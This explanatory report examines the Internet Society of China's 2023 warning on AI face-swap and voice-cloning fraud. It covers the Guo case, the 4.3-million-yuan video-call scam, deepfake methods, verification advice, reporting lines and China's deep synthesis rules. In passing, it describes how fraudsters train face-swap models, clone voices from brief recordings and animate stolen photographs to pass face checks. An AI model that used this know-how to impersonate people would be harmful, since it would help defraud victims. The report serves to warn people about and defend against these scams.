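# The Internet Society of China's 2023 warnings on AI face-swap and voice-cloning fraud

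## What happened in the spring of 2023, and who issued the warning?

On 24 May 2023 the Internet Society of China (ISC), the country's national association of internet companies and institutions, warned the public about fraud in which criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) to copy a person's face and voice. Face swapping replaces the face in an image, a video or a live call with another person's. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to generate speech that sounds like them. Under Chinese law, both are forms of deep synthesis, the term for using generative algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Two days before the warning, a leading topic on Chinese social media was the case of a businessman who had sent 4.3 million yuan (about US$610,000) to a fraudster after a faked video call.

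### The Guo case

Police identified the businessman only by his surname, Guo. As the legal representative of a technology company in Fuzhou, on China's southeast coast, he was the person entitled to act in the company's name. Around midday on 20 April 2023, he received a video call on WeChat, China's main messaging app, from someone who looked and sounded like a good friend. The police of Baotou, a city in Inner Mongolia, later described the call on their WeChat channel, and 21ST's *“AI换脸”又上热搜,有人10分钟被骗走430万!警方提醒* (2023) retold their account.

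The caller said that a friend of his was bidding for a contract in another city and needed to put down a deposit of 4.3 million yuan. He said the money had to move between company accounts, so he wanted to pass it through Guo's. He asked for Guo's account number, said that he had paid the money in, and sent a screenshot of the bank's transfer slip. Without checking whether the money had arrived, Guo sent 4.3 million yuan onward in two payments within ten minutes. He then called the friend the caller had impersonated, who knew nothing about it.

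Journalists differed on some details. China Daily reported that the friend himself was bidding for the contract, and Yicai Global's *China Uncovers Country's Largest AI Face-Swap Scam for Nearly USD610,000* (2023) described a request for a loan. But Guo said that the caller never mentioned borrowing and promised to pay him first. This matters because a friend's sudden request to borrow money is a familiar warning sign, and this caller appeared to be sending money.

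After Guo reported the fraud, the Fuzhou police asked police in Baotou to intercept the money at a bank there, which is how a theft in Fujian became public through a police force in Inner Mongolia. They stopped 3,368,400 yuan. The other 931,600 yuan, a little over a fifth of the total, was already gone, and police were still trying to recover it in late May. Yicai Global called the theft the largest of its kind in China so far. AFP noted in *China scammer uses AI to pose as man's friend, steal millions* (2023) that the Fuzhou news article that helped spread the story did not identify the perpetrators. The evidence that they used AI therefore consists of the police statement and Guo's memory of what he saw and heard.

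According to that account, AI supplied the face and the voice, and Guo took them as proof of identity. "I verified the face and the voice. So I let my guard down," he said. The rest of the scheme was ordinary deception. According to TechNode, the fraudster had first stolen the friend's WeChat account, so the call came from a contact Guo already had. Anyone with image-editing software can forge a transfer slip. The tender story explained why the money had to go through a company account, and since tender deposits have deadlines, it also gave Guo a reason to hurry. Even the voice did not strictly require AI. That month, the anti-fraud centre in Wuhan warned of thieves who take over a WeChat account, extract the owner's old voice messages and send them to the owner's friends to back up a request for money.

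Checking the account balance would have stopped the payment, and the video call worked because it made that check seem unnecessary. A second-channel check would also have stopped it. This means confirming a request by a route the requester did not choose, such as calling a number already known. Guo made that call only after he had paid.

Sixth Tone's *Scammers Dupe Man of Millions Using AI-Cloned Voice and Face* also covered another case in Fuzhou. An employee surnamed Li and colleagues lost 48,000 yuan to swindlers who used deepfake software to pose as his boss. A deepfake is a synthetic imitation of a real person.

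### How face swapping and voice cloning work

The classic method of face swapping uses a pair of neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. Weng Zhongming, a professor at Tianjin University, explained them to Yu (2023), in *“AI换脸诈骗潮”来了？*. The encoder reduces a photograph of a face to a list of numbers that capture its features, including, in effect, how far the mouth is open and which way the head is turned. The decoder draws a face from those numbers. One encoder can work for everybody, but each decoder draws only the person whose photographs it was trained on.

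A fraudster could train a decoder on pictures of Guo's friend and then sit in front of a camera. The encoder would turn each frame of the fraudster's face into numbers, and the decoder would turn those numbers into a picture of the friend's face with the fraudster's expressions and head movements. Together, these pictures would form a video in which the friend seems to talk.

A second pair of networks, called a generative adversarial network, makes the picture more convincing. A generator produces fake images, and a detector tries to tell them from real ones. Training adjusts the generator whenever the detector catches a fake, and adjusts the detector whenever it misses one. This continues until the detector can no longer tell the two apart. More training data generally produces a better fake.

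Weng put the effort at 600 to 3,000 photographs and 48 to 72 hours of training, using the actor Sylvester Stallone as his example. Those figures are now out of date, and even in 2023 they did not apply to every tool. Xiao Zihao, co-founder of the AI company RealAI, told Chen (2023), in *为何AI诈骗成功率那么高？*, that ordinary people could already make synthetic content from a few images or recordings with simple software. Sellers offered the more demanding tools ready-made. Yicai Global found a website offering a full set of models for live-streaming platforms at 35,000 yuan, and Yu found a developer selling packages for 499 to 2,888 yuan, in a product line that included live face swapping.

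A fraudster can put a swapped face into a video call by playing a clip prepared in advance or by swapping the face during the call. Xiao mentioned prepared clips as a common method. A clip cannot be made to respond to an unexpected question, so it suits a short call followed by text messages. Online tutorials for swapping faces in live-streams were circulating in China by May 2023. It is unclear from the published accounts which method was used in the call Guo saw. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *AI诈骗形式多样* (2025) reported that by April 2025 Wu Kegang, who heads the anti-fraud centre of the Ningxia regional police, was describing live swaps in video calls as an established technique. He added that the model still needed many photographs from different angles.

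To clone a voice, a user gives the software a recording of someone and types any sentence, which the software then plays in that person's voice, according to a consultant interviewed in *AI Fuels New, Frighteningly Effective Scams*, from AARP, the American association for older people. The program models how the person sounds separately from what the person said, so it can apply the sound to new words. Other software converts a caller's voice into the target's during a live conversation. The Wuhan anti-fraud centre said that swindlers collect voice samples by recording nuisance phone calls, among other methods.

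Fraudsters now need much less material. According to a police reminder of November 2026, in Sina's *视频通话里的熟人可能是AI生成！警惕AI换脸诈骗！民警提醒* (2026), one photograph and one voice clip are enough. The Beijing lawyer Meng (2026), in *当“孙子”的脸可以伪造*, puts the requirement at a few clear photographs and a short recording.

These figures come from public warnings, which did not present them as measurements, but a police case from Shandong province supports the part about the photograph. In June 2026, Xinhua's *揭秘“AI换脸”诈骗黑色产业链* (2026) described a gang that had bought stolen identity photographs and used AI tools to make the faces blink and shake their heads. Police seized more than 50,000 of these videos. The gang fed them to apps in place of the phone's camera image to pass the face checks that platforms require for account registration. Passing an automated check with a few seconds of blinking is easier than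 holding a conversation with someone who knows the face well.

### From a police notice to a national topic

The Baotou police bureau for telecom and online fraud released its account a month after the call, shortly before Monday 22 May 2023. That Monday, a media portal associated with the Fuzhou government also ran the story, and a hashtag meaning "AI fraud is breaking out" climbed the trending list on Weibo, China's large microblogging platform. By ten that evening, the topic had 170 million views and 9,579 discussions, according to Global Times' *Chinese netizens stay alert over AI scam* (2023). One user advised handling any loan of a large sum in person and never over video. Foreign outlets also covered the story, including Reuters in *‘Deepfake’ scam in China fans worries over AI-driven fraud*.

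On Tuesday 23 May, one of the hashtags, which TechNode translated as "AI crime overwhelms the country", disappeared. TechNode reported that it had 180 million views and was "seemingly removed" amid fears of copycat crimes, but did not establish who removed it. Those fears are a plausible reason, though the tag's wording may also have been one, since police later denied that there was a nationwide outbreak.

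The ISC issued its statement on Wednesday 24 May. It linked the fraud to the growing availability of deepfake tools and, with cases like Guo's in mind, urged people to verify a request by other means before sending money. The police had already given similar advice with the Guo case, and outlets including China Youth Net, a news site backed by the Communist Youth League, had posted warnings after the hashtag vanished. English-language readers learned of the ISC's statement through a China Daily article, which Asia News Network carried on 26 May as *Chinese authorities warn public against AI fraud* (2023).

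In 2025, the head of the anti-fraud centre in Kaili, a city in Guizhou province, was still citing Guo's case to journalists as a typical example of AI fraud.

### The Internet Society of China

The ISC was founded on 25 May 2001 and is based in Beijing. Its more than 70 founding organisations included network operators, equipment makers and research institutes, according to the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum (IGF, 2020). Despite its name, it has no connection with the international Internet Society. The Internet Society of China's *ALS Application form* (2015), filed with ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, lists about 600 individual members and 400 organisations. By 2020 the ISC had more than 1,200 members.

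In a profile for the same UN forum, the Internet Society of China describes itself as non-profit and non-governmental. It works under two government ministries, though it is not itself a government department. Article 4 of its founding articles of association (Internet Society of China, 2001) placed its operations under the instructions of the Ministry of Information Industry, and its supervision and administration under the Ministry of Civil Affairs, where it is registered as a social organisation. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) replaced the Ministry of Information Industry in 2008 and inherited its role.

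The ISC's ties to the state go beyond registration. Its 2001 articles bar it from changing its rules without the supervising ministry's approval, and require its president and secretary-general to adhere to the political line of the Communist Party. Shang Bing, its president in 2020, had earlier been a vice minister at MIIT and chairman of China Mobile, the state-owned phone operator. However, the ISC told ICANN in 2015 that it took no money from government bodies and was funded by membership fees, conference income and donations. "Quasi-governmental" is probably the fairest short description. When Yu sought comment on AI fraud in June 2023, the ISC official quoted was Hao Zhichao, head of a department whose name translates as "regulatory support".

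The ISC is close to a ministry but does not have a ministry's powers. It can write codes of conduct, make recommendations to government, and collect complaints through its 12321 centre, which takes public reports of spam and harmful content on phones and the internet. Under the articles, members must carry out its resolutions, but the heaviest penalty for a serious breach is loss of membership, and any member may leave by giving written notice.

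The *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002) is a voluntary code run by the Internet Society of China (ISC). If a signatory breaks it, the ISC can investigate, announce its findings to the other signatories and remove the offender from the pledge. The ISC cannot fine a company, order a platform to take down a face-swapping tool or compel a bank to freeze a transfer. Its warning of 24 May 2023 therefore placed no legal obligation on the public or internet companies.

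## What did the warning tell people to do, and does the advice work?

The ISC could not order anyone to act, so the warning's usefulness depended on how good its advice was. The details of that advice come from China Daily's English paraphrase, and the original Chinese may have been more exact.

### What the ISC advised

The ISC began by saying that deepfake technology was becoming more freely available, related products and services were multiplying, and people were increasingly using AI for crimes such as fraud and slander. It said that any text, voice, image or video might now be synthetic.

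The warning then gave four pieces of advice. People should not readily give strangers images of their faces, fingerprints or other biometric data. They should not disclose identity card details, bank card details or verification codes. They should manage their social media accounts carefully, especially when logging in on unfamiliar devices. And no matter who asks for money, they should verify the request by additional means, such as calling the person involved, before transferring it.

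The ISC official Hao Zhichao also spoke to the press in June. As quoted by Nanhai Today (2023) in *视频确认了 钱还是被骗了*, he wanted clear legal limits on AI and more attention to leaks of personal data, but offered no further advice to individuals.

### Would the advice have protected Guo?

Most of these precautions were for Guo's friend to take, because the fraud used the friend's face, voice and WeChat account. Guo himself could only have verified the request, the one step that would have stopped the payment.

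Better security on the friend's WeChat account would have made the scheme harder, because without the account the fraudster would have had to approach Guo as a new contact. An officer on the Ministry of Public Security's expert panel listed the stolen account among the things such a fraud requires, along with the impersonated person's identity details, many pictures of their face, voice recordings, and knowledge of how the two people know each other.

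Some people accept a new contact, though. Hunan Today (2023), in *《孤注一掷》热映*, described a case from Jinan, in Shandong province. An apparent relative messaged a young man surnamed Feng on the video app Douyin and asked him to add a new number on QQ, another messaging app. A seven-second video call convinced Feng that he recognized the face and voice. The caller then blamed a bad signal, switched to text and asked him to pass on some money, sending two screenshots of completed transfers as proof.

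Guarding biometric data could at most have made the fake harder to produce, and it is difficult for anyone who uses social media in an ordinary way. A lawyer living in Australia told AIX Caijing (2026), in *我被AI诈骗盯上了*, that fraudsters had repeatedly used his photographs to court people on dating sites. He had a little over 10,000 followers on two platforms, where he posted pictures of his workouts and travels. He would have had to stop posting to keep such pictures from fraudsters.

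A voice is even harder to keep private. A July 2026 CCTV News piece, *别对着陌生人的手机念数字！*, described callers who stay silent for five to ten seconds until the person who answers says "hello?" or "who is it?". Those few seconds of speech may be enough to clone the voice. Identity photographs can leak even if their owners make no mistakes. The Shandong gang that made blinking videos paid 5 to 10 yuan for each person's details, and police told Xinhua that such data comes from hackers who break into poorly protected institutions and from employees who sell records.

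Guo authorised his payment himself, and in the published accounts, identity cards, bank cards and verification codes played no part in it. Keeping them secret protects against a different crime, in which the fraudster poses as the victim to a bank or a platform. AI has created new ways to commit that crime. According to CCTV News, gangs have had an elderly person ask a passer-by to read a bank card number aloud to a phone on a video call. The gang captures the passer-by's face and voice and uses them to take out online loans in that person's name.

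### Video calls as proof of identity

Guo had checked who was calling by looking at the face and listening to the voice. Some of the advice published after his case still recommended that check. On 14 June 2023, a Nanhai Today page carried the headline "Confirmed by video, but the money was still lost" (translated), but its tips suggested confirming a person's identity "by phone, video or other means". On 9 August, Hang Seng Bank (China) advised customers to switch to another channel, such as a phone call or questions over video.

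The bank's advice is better than it may sound because it tells customers to switch to a different channel. If Guo had hung up and video-called his friend through another app, he would probably have reached the real friend. Switching apps would have protected him, and seeing a face would have added little. A customer who remembers only that video is a good way to check could repeat Guo's mistake.

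Other guidance was clearer. In November 2023 China's financial regulator, the National Financial Regulatory Administration, warned that a familiar voice on the phone or a video of an apparent acquaintance could be part of a fraud. It suggested asking something only the two people would know, contacting the person another way, meeting in person, or asking their friends or family. It advised anyone who still could not confirm the person's identity to avoid paying. Chin (2025), in *[AI Scams] What you see or hear may not be real!*, warned Hong Kong investors that even live video calls may be fake. An undated Hang Seng Bank guide likewise tells businesses not to assume that a phone or video call is genuine.

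### Looking for flaws in the picture

Other advisers told people to look for visual flaws, but China Daily's account of the ISC's warning does not include this advice. In June 2023 Yu passed on the tip that fake faces rarely or never blink, because most are made from photographs of people with their eyes open. Other signs were lips out of sync with the voice, blurring, and frozen or discoloured pictures.

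The tip about blinking was already out of date. In April 2021, police in Hefei had broken up a gang that turned still photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked, frowned and opened their mouths. Xinhua reported in 2022 that the videos cost 2 to 10 yuan each.

In March 2024, police recommended asking the caller to touch their nose or shake their head, according to CGTN's *Scammers now use AI to fake video calls*, and added that most AI-generated videos could not last more than a few seconds. In April 2025, the Ningxia police official Wu Kegang suggested asking the caller to blink three times, touch their nose, or pass a hand in front of their face. He told the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, in an article that Zhejiang Fazhi Bao reprinted, that the other person should watch for a delay or an unnatural distortion.

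These requests defeat a clip prepared in advance, and they can also disrupt a live face swap. The software has to track the fraudster's face in every frame, and a hand hides part of it. Turning the head causes problems if the software was trained mostly on front views of the target's face. One man interviewed by AIX Caijing, who had studied computing, asked a woman he had met online to turn her head to the side during a video call. She refused, and he concluded that she was a fraudster using a face swap.

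But the test works only while the software has the weakness. The developer Yu found in 2023 was already telling customers to train the program on footage of a face from the front, the side and other angles, which corrects a bad profile view. Developers also have legitimate reasons to fix such faults, since performers who swap faces on live-streams also turn their heads and touch their faces. Criminals benefit from these fixes too. In a 2025 analysis of criminal deepfake tools, the security company Trend Micro found that criminals can use commercial products made for other purposes, and that these products had become more powerful, cheaper and easier to use.

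Warning signs in written fraud have also become less reliable. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) notes that AI can correct human errors that might otherwise have served as warning signs.

For this reason, a visual test is more informative when the caller fails it. If the face tears when a hand crosses it, that is a good reason to hang up, but a smooth picture may only mean that the fraudster has good software. The caller also controls how long you can look, as Feng's seven seconds show, and can blame any flaw on the connection.

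Even in 2023, specialists doubted that people could spot fakes just by looking. Yan Xiaoling, whose team had worked with the internet company Tencent on detecting fraud since 2012, told Xinmin Weekly (2023) that she would struggle to tell AI output from human work by eye. Xiao Zihao of RealAI said in the same magazine that traditional ways of spotting fakes were becoming less effective as swapped faces and cloned voices improved.

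The lawyer in Australia told AIX Caijing about a woman who had grown suspicious of a man she met online and asked for a video call. He took nearly an hour to prepare. The face on the screen matched his photographs, which were actually the lawyer's. She thought the voice did not suit the face and the expressions looked slightly unnatural. She tested him repeatedly, but the call did not settle her doubts. She then searched for the photographs online and found the lawyer's own account. The fraudster had been urging her to put US$50,000 into an overseas investment app.

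In the other, a businessman in Quanzhou was on a voice channel for gamers in mid-2025 when someone spoke to him in what sounded exactly like a friend's voice, then asked by text for 5,000 yuan. He heard nothing wrong, but the sum made him suspicious, and he then noticed that his real friend was listed as offline. He thinks the fraudster had listened in on their game and cloned the voice, though he never saw proof. Both targets escaped, and people who escape are more likely than most to have noticed something odd, so these stories cannot show how often a fake succeeds.

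Software may detect fakes better than people do. Xiao said that RealAI's usual detection methods reached 99.9% accuracy on public test sets, though a fraudster's newest tool may produce fakes unlike any in those sets. In 2026 the police added a detector to their national anti-fraud app. It checks uploaded pictures, video, audio or text for traces of AI, China Youth Daily (2026) reported in *九大反诈利器帮你捂紧“钱袋子”*. To check a live call, a user would have to record part of it first, so hanging up and phoning the friend would be quicker.

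Movement tests also fit poorly with newer safety advice. In *AI陷阱大揭秘*, its piece for China's national cybersecurity week in September 2026, Guangming Net (2026) told people to be very wary of any request to make set movements or read out numbers, because criminals use such footage to fake the videos that financial platforms require for identity checks. A fraudster calling from a stolen account could get this footage by asking the target to blink and turn her head to prove who she is.

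### Checking by another route

Checking a request through a second channel works regardless of the quality of the fake, because the real friend can answer the phone and say that he asked for nothing. To prevent this, the fraudster would have to control the second channel too, and better image software does not let him do that. In Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a manager surnamed Zhang sent 200,000 yuan within twenty minutes of a video call from his supposed boss. He discovered the fraud that afternoon when he reported to his real boss in person, and speaking to him before the transfer would have prevented the loss.

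A question that only the real person can answer has a similar advantage, because it tests what the caller knows. Wu suggested asking for a birthday, a phone number or the person's tastes, but stolen records often reveal the birthday, because a Chinese identity number contains the holder's date of birth. Someone who has taken over a WeChat account may also find answers in its old messages. A question about something the two people did together and never discussed online is safer.

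The second-channel check fails if the victim calls back on a stolen WeChat account or calls a "new number" supplied by the requester, because both reach the thief. The victim has to call a number they already had, or go through someone else who knows the person. The ISC's advice to call the person involved, at least in China Daily's paraphrase, left out this detail.

A saved contact name can mislead if a criminal controls the phone. In Yantai, Shandong, a mother and daughter trusted a call because the screen showed the name of Douyin's official customer service. Police told CCTV News (2026), in *号码备注可远程篡改！*, that the fraudster had used remote-control software to save his own overseas number in the mother's contacts under that name. An officer showed reporters how easily the software could also relabel an existing contact. The case involved no deepfake, but with the same trick, someone calling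 a "friend" back to check would reach the fraudster unless they used a different phone.

Fear can keep a victim from checking whether a call is real. CGTN described a woman who received a video call from her daughter, who appeared to have been kidnapped. The call was AI-generated, and police found the daughter safe. A parent may be afraid to hang up on such a call, and an unanswered call to the daughter's own phone would seem to confirm the kidnapping. The regulator's suggestion to ask friends or family is most useful here, because a relative can call the daughter while the parent stays on the line.

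The check also requires a real acquaintance to call. The woman who found the lawyer's account had never known him, so she had no trusted number for him and no old friend who could say whether the caller was genuine. When a relationship began online, the safer rule is to send no money.

Businesses can avoid leaving payment decisions to the person under pressure. Hang Seng Bank's guide recommends a fixed procedure for paying any new recipient, which staff may not bypass however much they trust the person asking. The tips in Nanhai Today also included setting transfers to arrive after two or 24 hours. If the bank Guo's company used offered such a delay, setting it might have given him time to cancel both payments after he called his friend.

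## How does the warning relate to the 12321 centre and the deep synthesis rules?

The ISC runs the 12321 centre, one of the Chinese centres where people can report suspicious requests. It is unclear whether the ISC's warning of 24 May 2023 told readers to use the centre, or whether it cited the deep synthesis provisions, the government rules on face swapping, voice cloning and similar techniques that had taken effect that January. China Daily described the rules directly after the ISC's statement, but the ISC may not have mentioned them itself. The rules' known link to the ISC is that they encourage industry associations to promote good conduct among deep synthesis companies.

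### The 12321 centre

The Internet Society of China (ISC) says in its profile for the UN forum that it created the 12321 centre in 2008. Pichugin (2025), in *The service system of complaints of the PRC's population*, describes the centre as a joint initiative of the ISC and MIIT, the ministry that oversees the ISC's work. People can contact the centre by phone, text message, email, app, website, WeChat or Weibo.

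The centre accepts reports about websites, forums, email, text messages, phone calls and faxes. Most of its work concerns spam. Beijing Municipal Government's *What should I do if I am getting inundated by spam messages?* passes on the China Consumers Association's advice to keep a record of unwanted advertising and call 12321. But the centre also covers fraud, so someone could report the number a swindler called from. A video call from a friend's stolen WeChat account, like the one Guo received, fits the centre's categories less clearly.

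According to Pichugin, the centre collects and processes the reports, passes them to the responsible authorities, monitors how phone operators handle complaints, and helps law enforcement find patterns in them. When someone reports a spam text, the immediate result should be that the sender's number stops sending them advertising. Hao Zhichao, the ISC official who spoke to the press in June 2023, explained this procedure in a China National Radio interview, *市民举报垃圾短信被拉黑*, when he was the centre's director.

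The interview followed a complaint from a man in Chengdu surnamed Zhou. After he reported spam to 12321 several times, he stopped receiving notices from his bank and verification codes from apps. A company that sends texts for businesses told him his number was on a blacklist. To get off it, he would have to supply a copy of his identity card and promise in writing not to complain again. Hao said a block should cover only advertising, and blamed companies whose crude systems stopped every message.

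MIIT's quarterly notices describe some of the later steps. *关于2023年第三季度电信服务质量的通告* (2023) reports that the ministry told phone companies to investigate leads from spam complaints, and sent leads about the businesses behind the marketing to those industries' regulators. In the same quarter, the ISC worked with app stores and security-testing companies to remove 63 harmful phone apps. The ministry described this as industry self-discipline.

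Recent complaint totals for the centre are hard to find. It published monthly figures from September 2016 to February 2019 and then stopped, according to the online dataset *China — 12321 telecom-spam report statistics*. *骚扰电话是一毛钱成本的完美生意* (An Shenguo, 2026) gives later figures from MIIT notices. In the second quarter of 2020, the centre received 166,170 complaints about nuisance calls, 34,001 about spam texts and 27,599 reports of fraudulent calls and texts. Fraud reports made up about 12% of the three categories combined.

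By the first quarter of 2023, complaints about nuisance calls had fallen to 58,000. An cautions that such figures include only people annoyed enough to file a complaint. Many others block calls instead. The number of users who had signed up for the phone companies' blocking service passed 600 million at the end of 2023 and reached 1.06 billion by May 2025.

As summarised by China Electronics News (2026), the notice for the fourth quarter of 2025 gives percentages without totals. Debt collection, loan offers and other financial matters accounted for 81.0% of complaints about unsolicited messages. These categories do not show how many reports involved a copied face or voice.

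### Which line can stop a payment?

Someone who has just sent money to a fraudster should call 110, the police emergency number, rather than the 12321 centre, which has no power over bank accounts. Meng advises victims to say that they have been defrauded, ask for an emergency stop on the payment, and mention that the caller used a fake face or voice. They can also go to any local branch of the bank that holds the account. If the money has already moved on, the bank or payment company reports the onward transfer to the police through a shared platform, and the police decide whether to extend the stop to the next account. Speed matters because each transfer makes the money harder to recover. In Guo's case, police and a bank recovered most of the money this way.

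The police also run an anti-fraud line, 96110. Officers use it to phone people who appear to be dealing with a scammer, and the public can call it for advice or to report a suspicious approach. It is therefore most useful before a payment. Meng tells people who have already paid to call 110.

The number 12377 belongs to the reporting centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. According to Pichugin, that centre also began with the ISC, in 2004, and the CAC took it over in 2014. It takes reports of illegal or harmful online content in nine categories, including fraud, pornography, gambling, rumours and violations of personal rights. It would be the right place to report a fake video posted online, but it cannot stop a payment either.

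The 12377 system receives far more reports than 12321's published figures show for that centre. In August 2025 the CAC's centre, local offices and major websites together received 19.464 million reports, according to Xinhua's *今年8月全国受理网络违法和不良信息举报1946.4万件* (2025). The centre itself received 426,000 of them, and the websites received most of the rest. GMT8 Press' *In April of this year, a total of 16.861 million reports* (2026) states that the centre received 453,000 in April 2026. These totals cover all kinds of illegal and harmful content, so they do not measure how common AI fraud is.

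### What the deep synthesis provisions require

The CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the provisions on 25 November 2022. Under Article 3, the CAC coordinates supervision, and the other two supervise within their own fields. The provisions took effect on 10 January 2023, a hundred days before Guo's video call.

Article 5 of the deep synthesis rules is the clause most relevant to the ISC. Its official Chinese text encourages industry organisations to strengthen self-discipline, set standards, and urge deep synthesis companies to operate lawfully and accept public scrutiny. It does not name the ISC or give associations any power to punish. It concerns how associations deal with companies, whereas the May warning advised the public. The ISC's 2002 pledge for internet companies is closer to what Article 5 describes.

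Article 6 bars everyone from using deep synthesis services for activities the law already prohibits, including those that violate other people's rights. Most of the remaining duties fall on providers, the organisations or individuals who offer such services. The table applies the main duties to an imagined version of the Guo case in which the fraudster used a face-swap app from a law-abiding Chinese company.

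| Article | What the provider must do | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Verify users' real identities, for example by phone or identity card number, before letting them publish | Police could have asked the company who the user was |
| 10 | Review what users put in and what the software produces | A reviewer might have noticed a suspicious use of one man's face |
| 12 | Offer an easy way to complain, with published deadlines for a reply | The friend could have complained once he learned of the fake |
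| 14 | Prompt users to tell the person whose face or voice they edit, and to get that person's separate consent | The fraudster would have seen a reminder to ask the friend |
| 16 | Add a label that does not interfere with use, and keep logs | Investigators could have traced the video more easily |
| 17 | Add a prominent label if the result could mislead the public | Guo might have seen that the face was synthetic |

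Article 14 obliges the company to prompt the user to get consent, but not to contact the person in the pictures or check that they have agreed, so a fraudster can ignore the prompt. The identity check also has a known weakness, since criminals such as the Shandong gang have used stolen photographs to register accounts in other people's names.

A prominent label would have helped Guo most directly, because he would have seen it before paying. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove, alter or hide the labels, but a person preparing to steal 4.3 million yuan has little reason to obey that rule, and cropping the picture might remove a notice at its edge.

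Other duties apply before an app reaches its users. Article 15 requires a security assessment of tools that generate or edit faces and voices, and Article 13 requires app stores to check that deep synthesis apps have completed the required assessments and filings. Article 19 requires providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file their algorithms with the regulator. Companies had filed more than 2,800 algorithms by early 2025, according to Conventus Law's *Deep Synthesis Not Deepfake*.

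### Where the rules do not help

The published accounts do not identify the software the fraudster used on Guo. If he ran an open-source program on his own computer, no company would have checked his identity, reviewed the friend's photographs or kept a log. He could also have used a version that adds no label.

Article 2 applies the provisions to deep synthesis services offered within mainland China. But a foreign company with no presence there might never file its algorithm or answer a request from Chinese police, even if a user in China could reach its website.

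Yu reported in June 2023 that close supervision had pushed many sellers inside China into private channels on social media and video platforms. One seller charged 2,000 yuan for software with one celebrity's face, and 500 yuan for each additional custom face. The seller also offered to blend a customer's face with a star's, to reduce the risk of a claim over the star's image. The provisions can apply to individual sellers as well as companies, but an app store cannot check a program sold through private messages.

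Article 22 of the provisions also leaves penalties to existing laws and regulations, with heavier punishment for serious consequences and prosecution where there is a crime. In *Deep synthesis must be kept in check to prevent its misuse*, Shuai (2023), a lecturer at the Communist Party's Central Party School, credited the provisions with setting clear limits on copying faces and voices, but wanted the law to define improper uses and their consequences more clearly. Shuai also recommended more research into digital watermarks and ways to trace synthetic content.

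### Fraud law already covered the crime

On 25 June 2023, a month after the ISC's warning, Zang Tiewei, spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission of the national legislature's standing committee, said that the Criminal Law and the 2022 Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law already covered AI fraud. According to Global Times' *China's legislature to enhance law enforcement against 'deepfake' scam* (2023), he saw no fundamental difference between AI fraud and traditional fraud. He said that the anti-fraud law also penalises people who give technical help. He added that the legislature was studying legal questions about AI, and urged people to confirm requests for money before paying.

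Zang was right about Guo's case. Article 266 of the Criminal Law punishes people who obtain property by deception, whether they use a forged letter or a synthetic face. The sentence depends mainly on the amount. Meng explains that the top band starts at 500,000 yuan and carries ten years to life in prison. Guo lost more than eight times that amount. Frauds too small to prosecute individually can also be treated together as a crime if someone commits several within two years.

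The criminal liability of someone who only supplies the software depends on what they knew. A developer who plans the fraud with the caller can be an accomplice, and one who knowingly helps without joining the plan may be guilty of assisting online crime. If the developer denies knowing, investigators can look at the price, the method of payment and the developer's messages with the caller. A seller who openly offers software for live-streaming entertainment is harder to convict than one who advises a customer on fooling a relative.

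Selling people's face images or voice samples can be a separate crime, that of infringing citizens' personal information. The offence counts as serious once illegal earnings reach 5,000 yuan. The Shandong gang paid at most 10 yuan for each person's identity details, and a seller charging that price would reach the threshold after 500 sales.

Meng also describes a court case from Shaoxing, in Zhejiang province, in which the defendants animated still photographs so that the faces blinked and nodded, which got them past face checks. They used the accounts to buy up goods for resale, so the case did not involve fraud. The court found the buyers and the people who supplied the technique guilty of illegally controlling a computer system, and those who sold the personal data guilty of infringing personal information. Prosecutors can therefore act against some uses of synthetic faces before anyone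 loses money to a scammer posing as a friend.

Guo's friend could also sue for the misuse of his face and voice. The Civil Code protects a person's image against digital forgery and gives voices similar protection, even when the forger made no profit. But he would first need to find out who was responsible.

That is also the main limit of Zang's answer. Chinese courts have jurisdiction if either the act or its result takes place in China, so calling from abroad does not give a fraudster immunity. But Meng acknowledges that foreign evidence is hard to collect, suspects are hard to arrest and money moves quickly. Existing law can punish fraudsters whom police catch, but it offers much less to victims whose money has already left the country.

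### Labelling rules and a new draft law

More detailed labelling rules, issued jointly by the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, took effect on 1 September 2025. They distinguish explicit labels, such as words, sounds or symbols that a viewer can notice, from implicit labels, which sit in a file's metadata and help investigators trace its origin.

In late 2025, the CAC's targets included content without explicit or implicit labels and people who used AI to impersonate public figures in live-stream sales, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). In the first half of 2026, police inspected AI services more than 600 times and took action more than 30 times, with measures ranging from warnings to closures, according to He Liang's *公安部：多措并举应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪* (2026).

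These labels are most useful for videos that spread publicly. Someone watching a live call has no file whose metadata they could check, and a fraudster with his own software can omit both kinds of label. Another police measure described by He may be more relevant to private calls. Police analyse data for patterns such as frequent video calls from strangers, silent calls that may be used to record a voice, and video requests from abroad. They then warn local officers, who try to reach the likely victim before a payment is made. Guo's call would not have matched the stranger pattern, because it came from his friend's account.

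At a press conference on 24 July 2026, Jiang Guoli, head of the police ministry's criminal investigation bureau, also set out plans for new rules. The ministry was promoting a Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, studying a security review system to keep criminals from misusing AI services, and working on safety standards for deep synthesis images.

The draft *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law* (2026) opened for public comment in January. Article 4 would put the police ministry in charge of preventing online crime, with the CAC and other bodies responsible for their own fields. Article 2 would extend the law to foreign organisations and individuals who serve users in mainland China, if they break the law and harm citizens or the public interest. That would give China a clearer legal claim against a foreign face-swap service than the 2022 provisions do. China could still enforce that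 claim only if the service had staff or assets within its reach, or if another government cooperated.

The cybercrime law was still some way from adoption in autumn 2026. On 30 October, the Legislative Affairs Commission announced the main bills for the standing committee's next session, and *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (Wei Zhezhe, 2026) does not list it among them.

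## How common was this fraud in 2023, and how common is it now?

The ISC warned in May 2023 that people were increasingly using AI for fraud, but China Daily's account of the warning includes no figures. About two weeks later, the police told Xinhua, the state news agency, that talk of a nationwide outbreak was false and that fewer than ten such cases had occurred in the country.

### Fewer than ten cases

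Police said in a Xinhua report, which newspapers were printing by 9 June, that face-swap and voice-cloning fraud made up a very small share of cases. They said it still deserved close attention because criminals could misuse one-click face-swapping apps.

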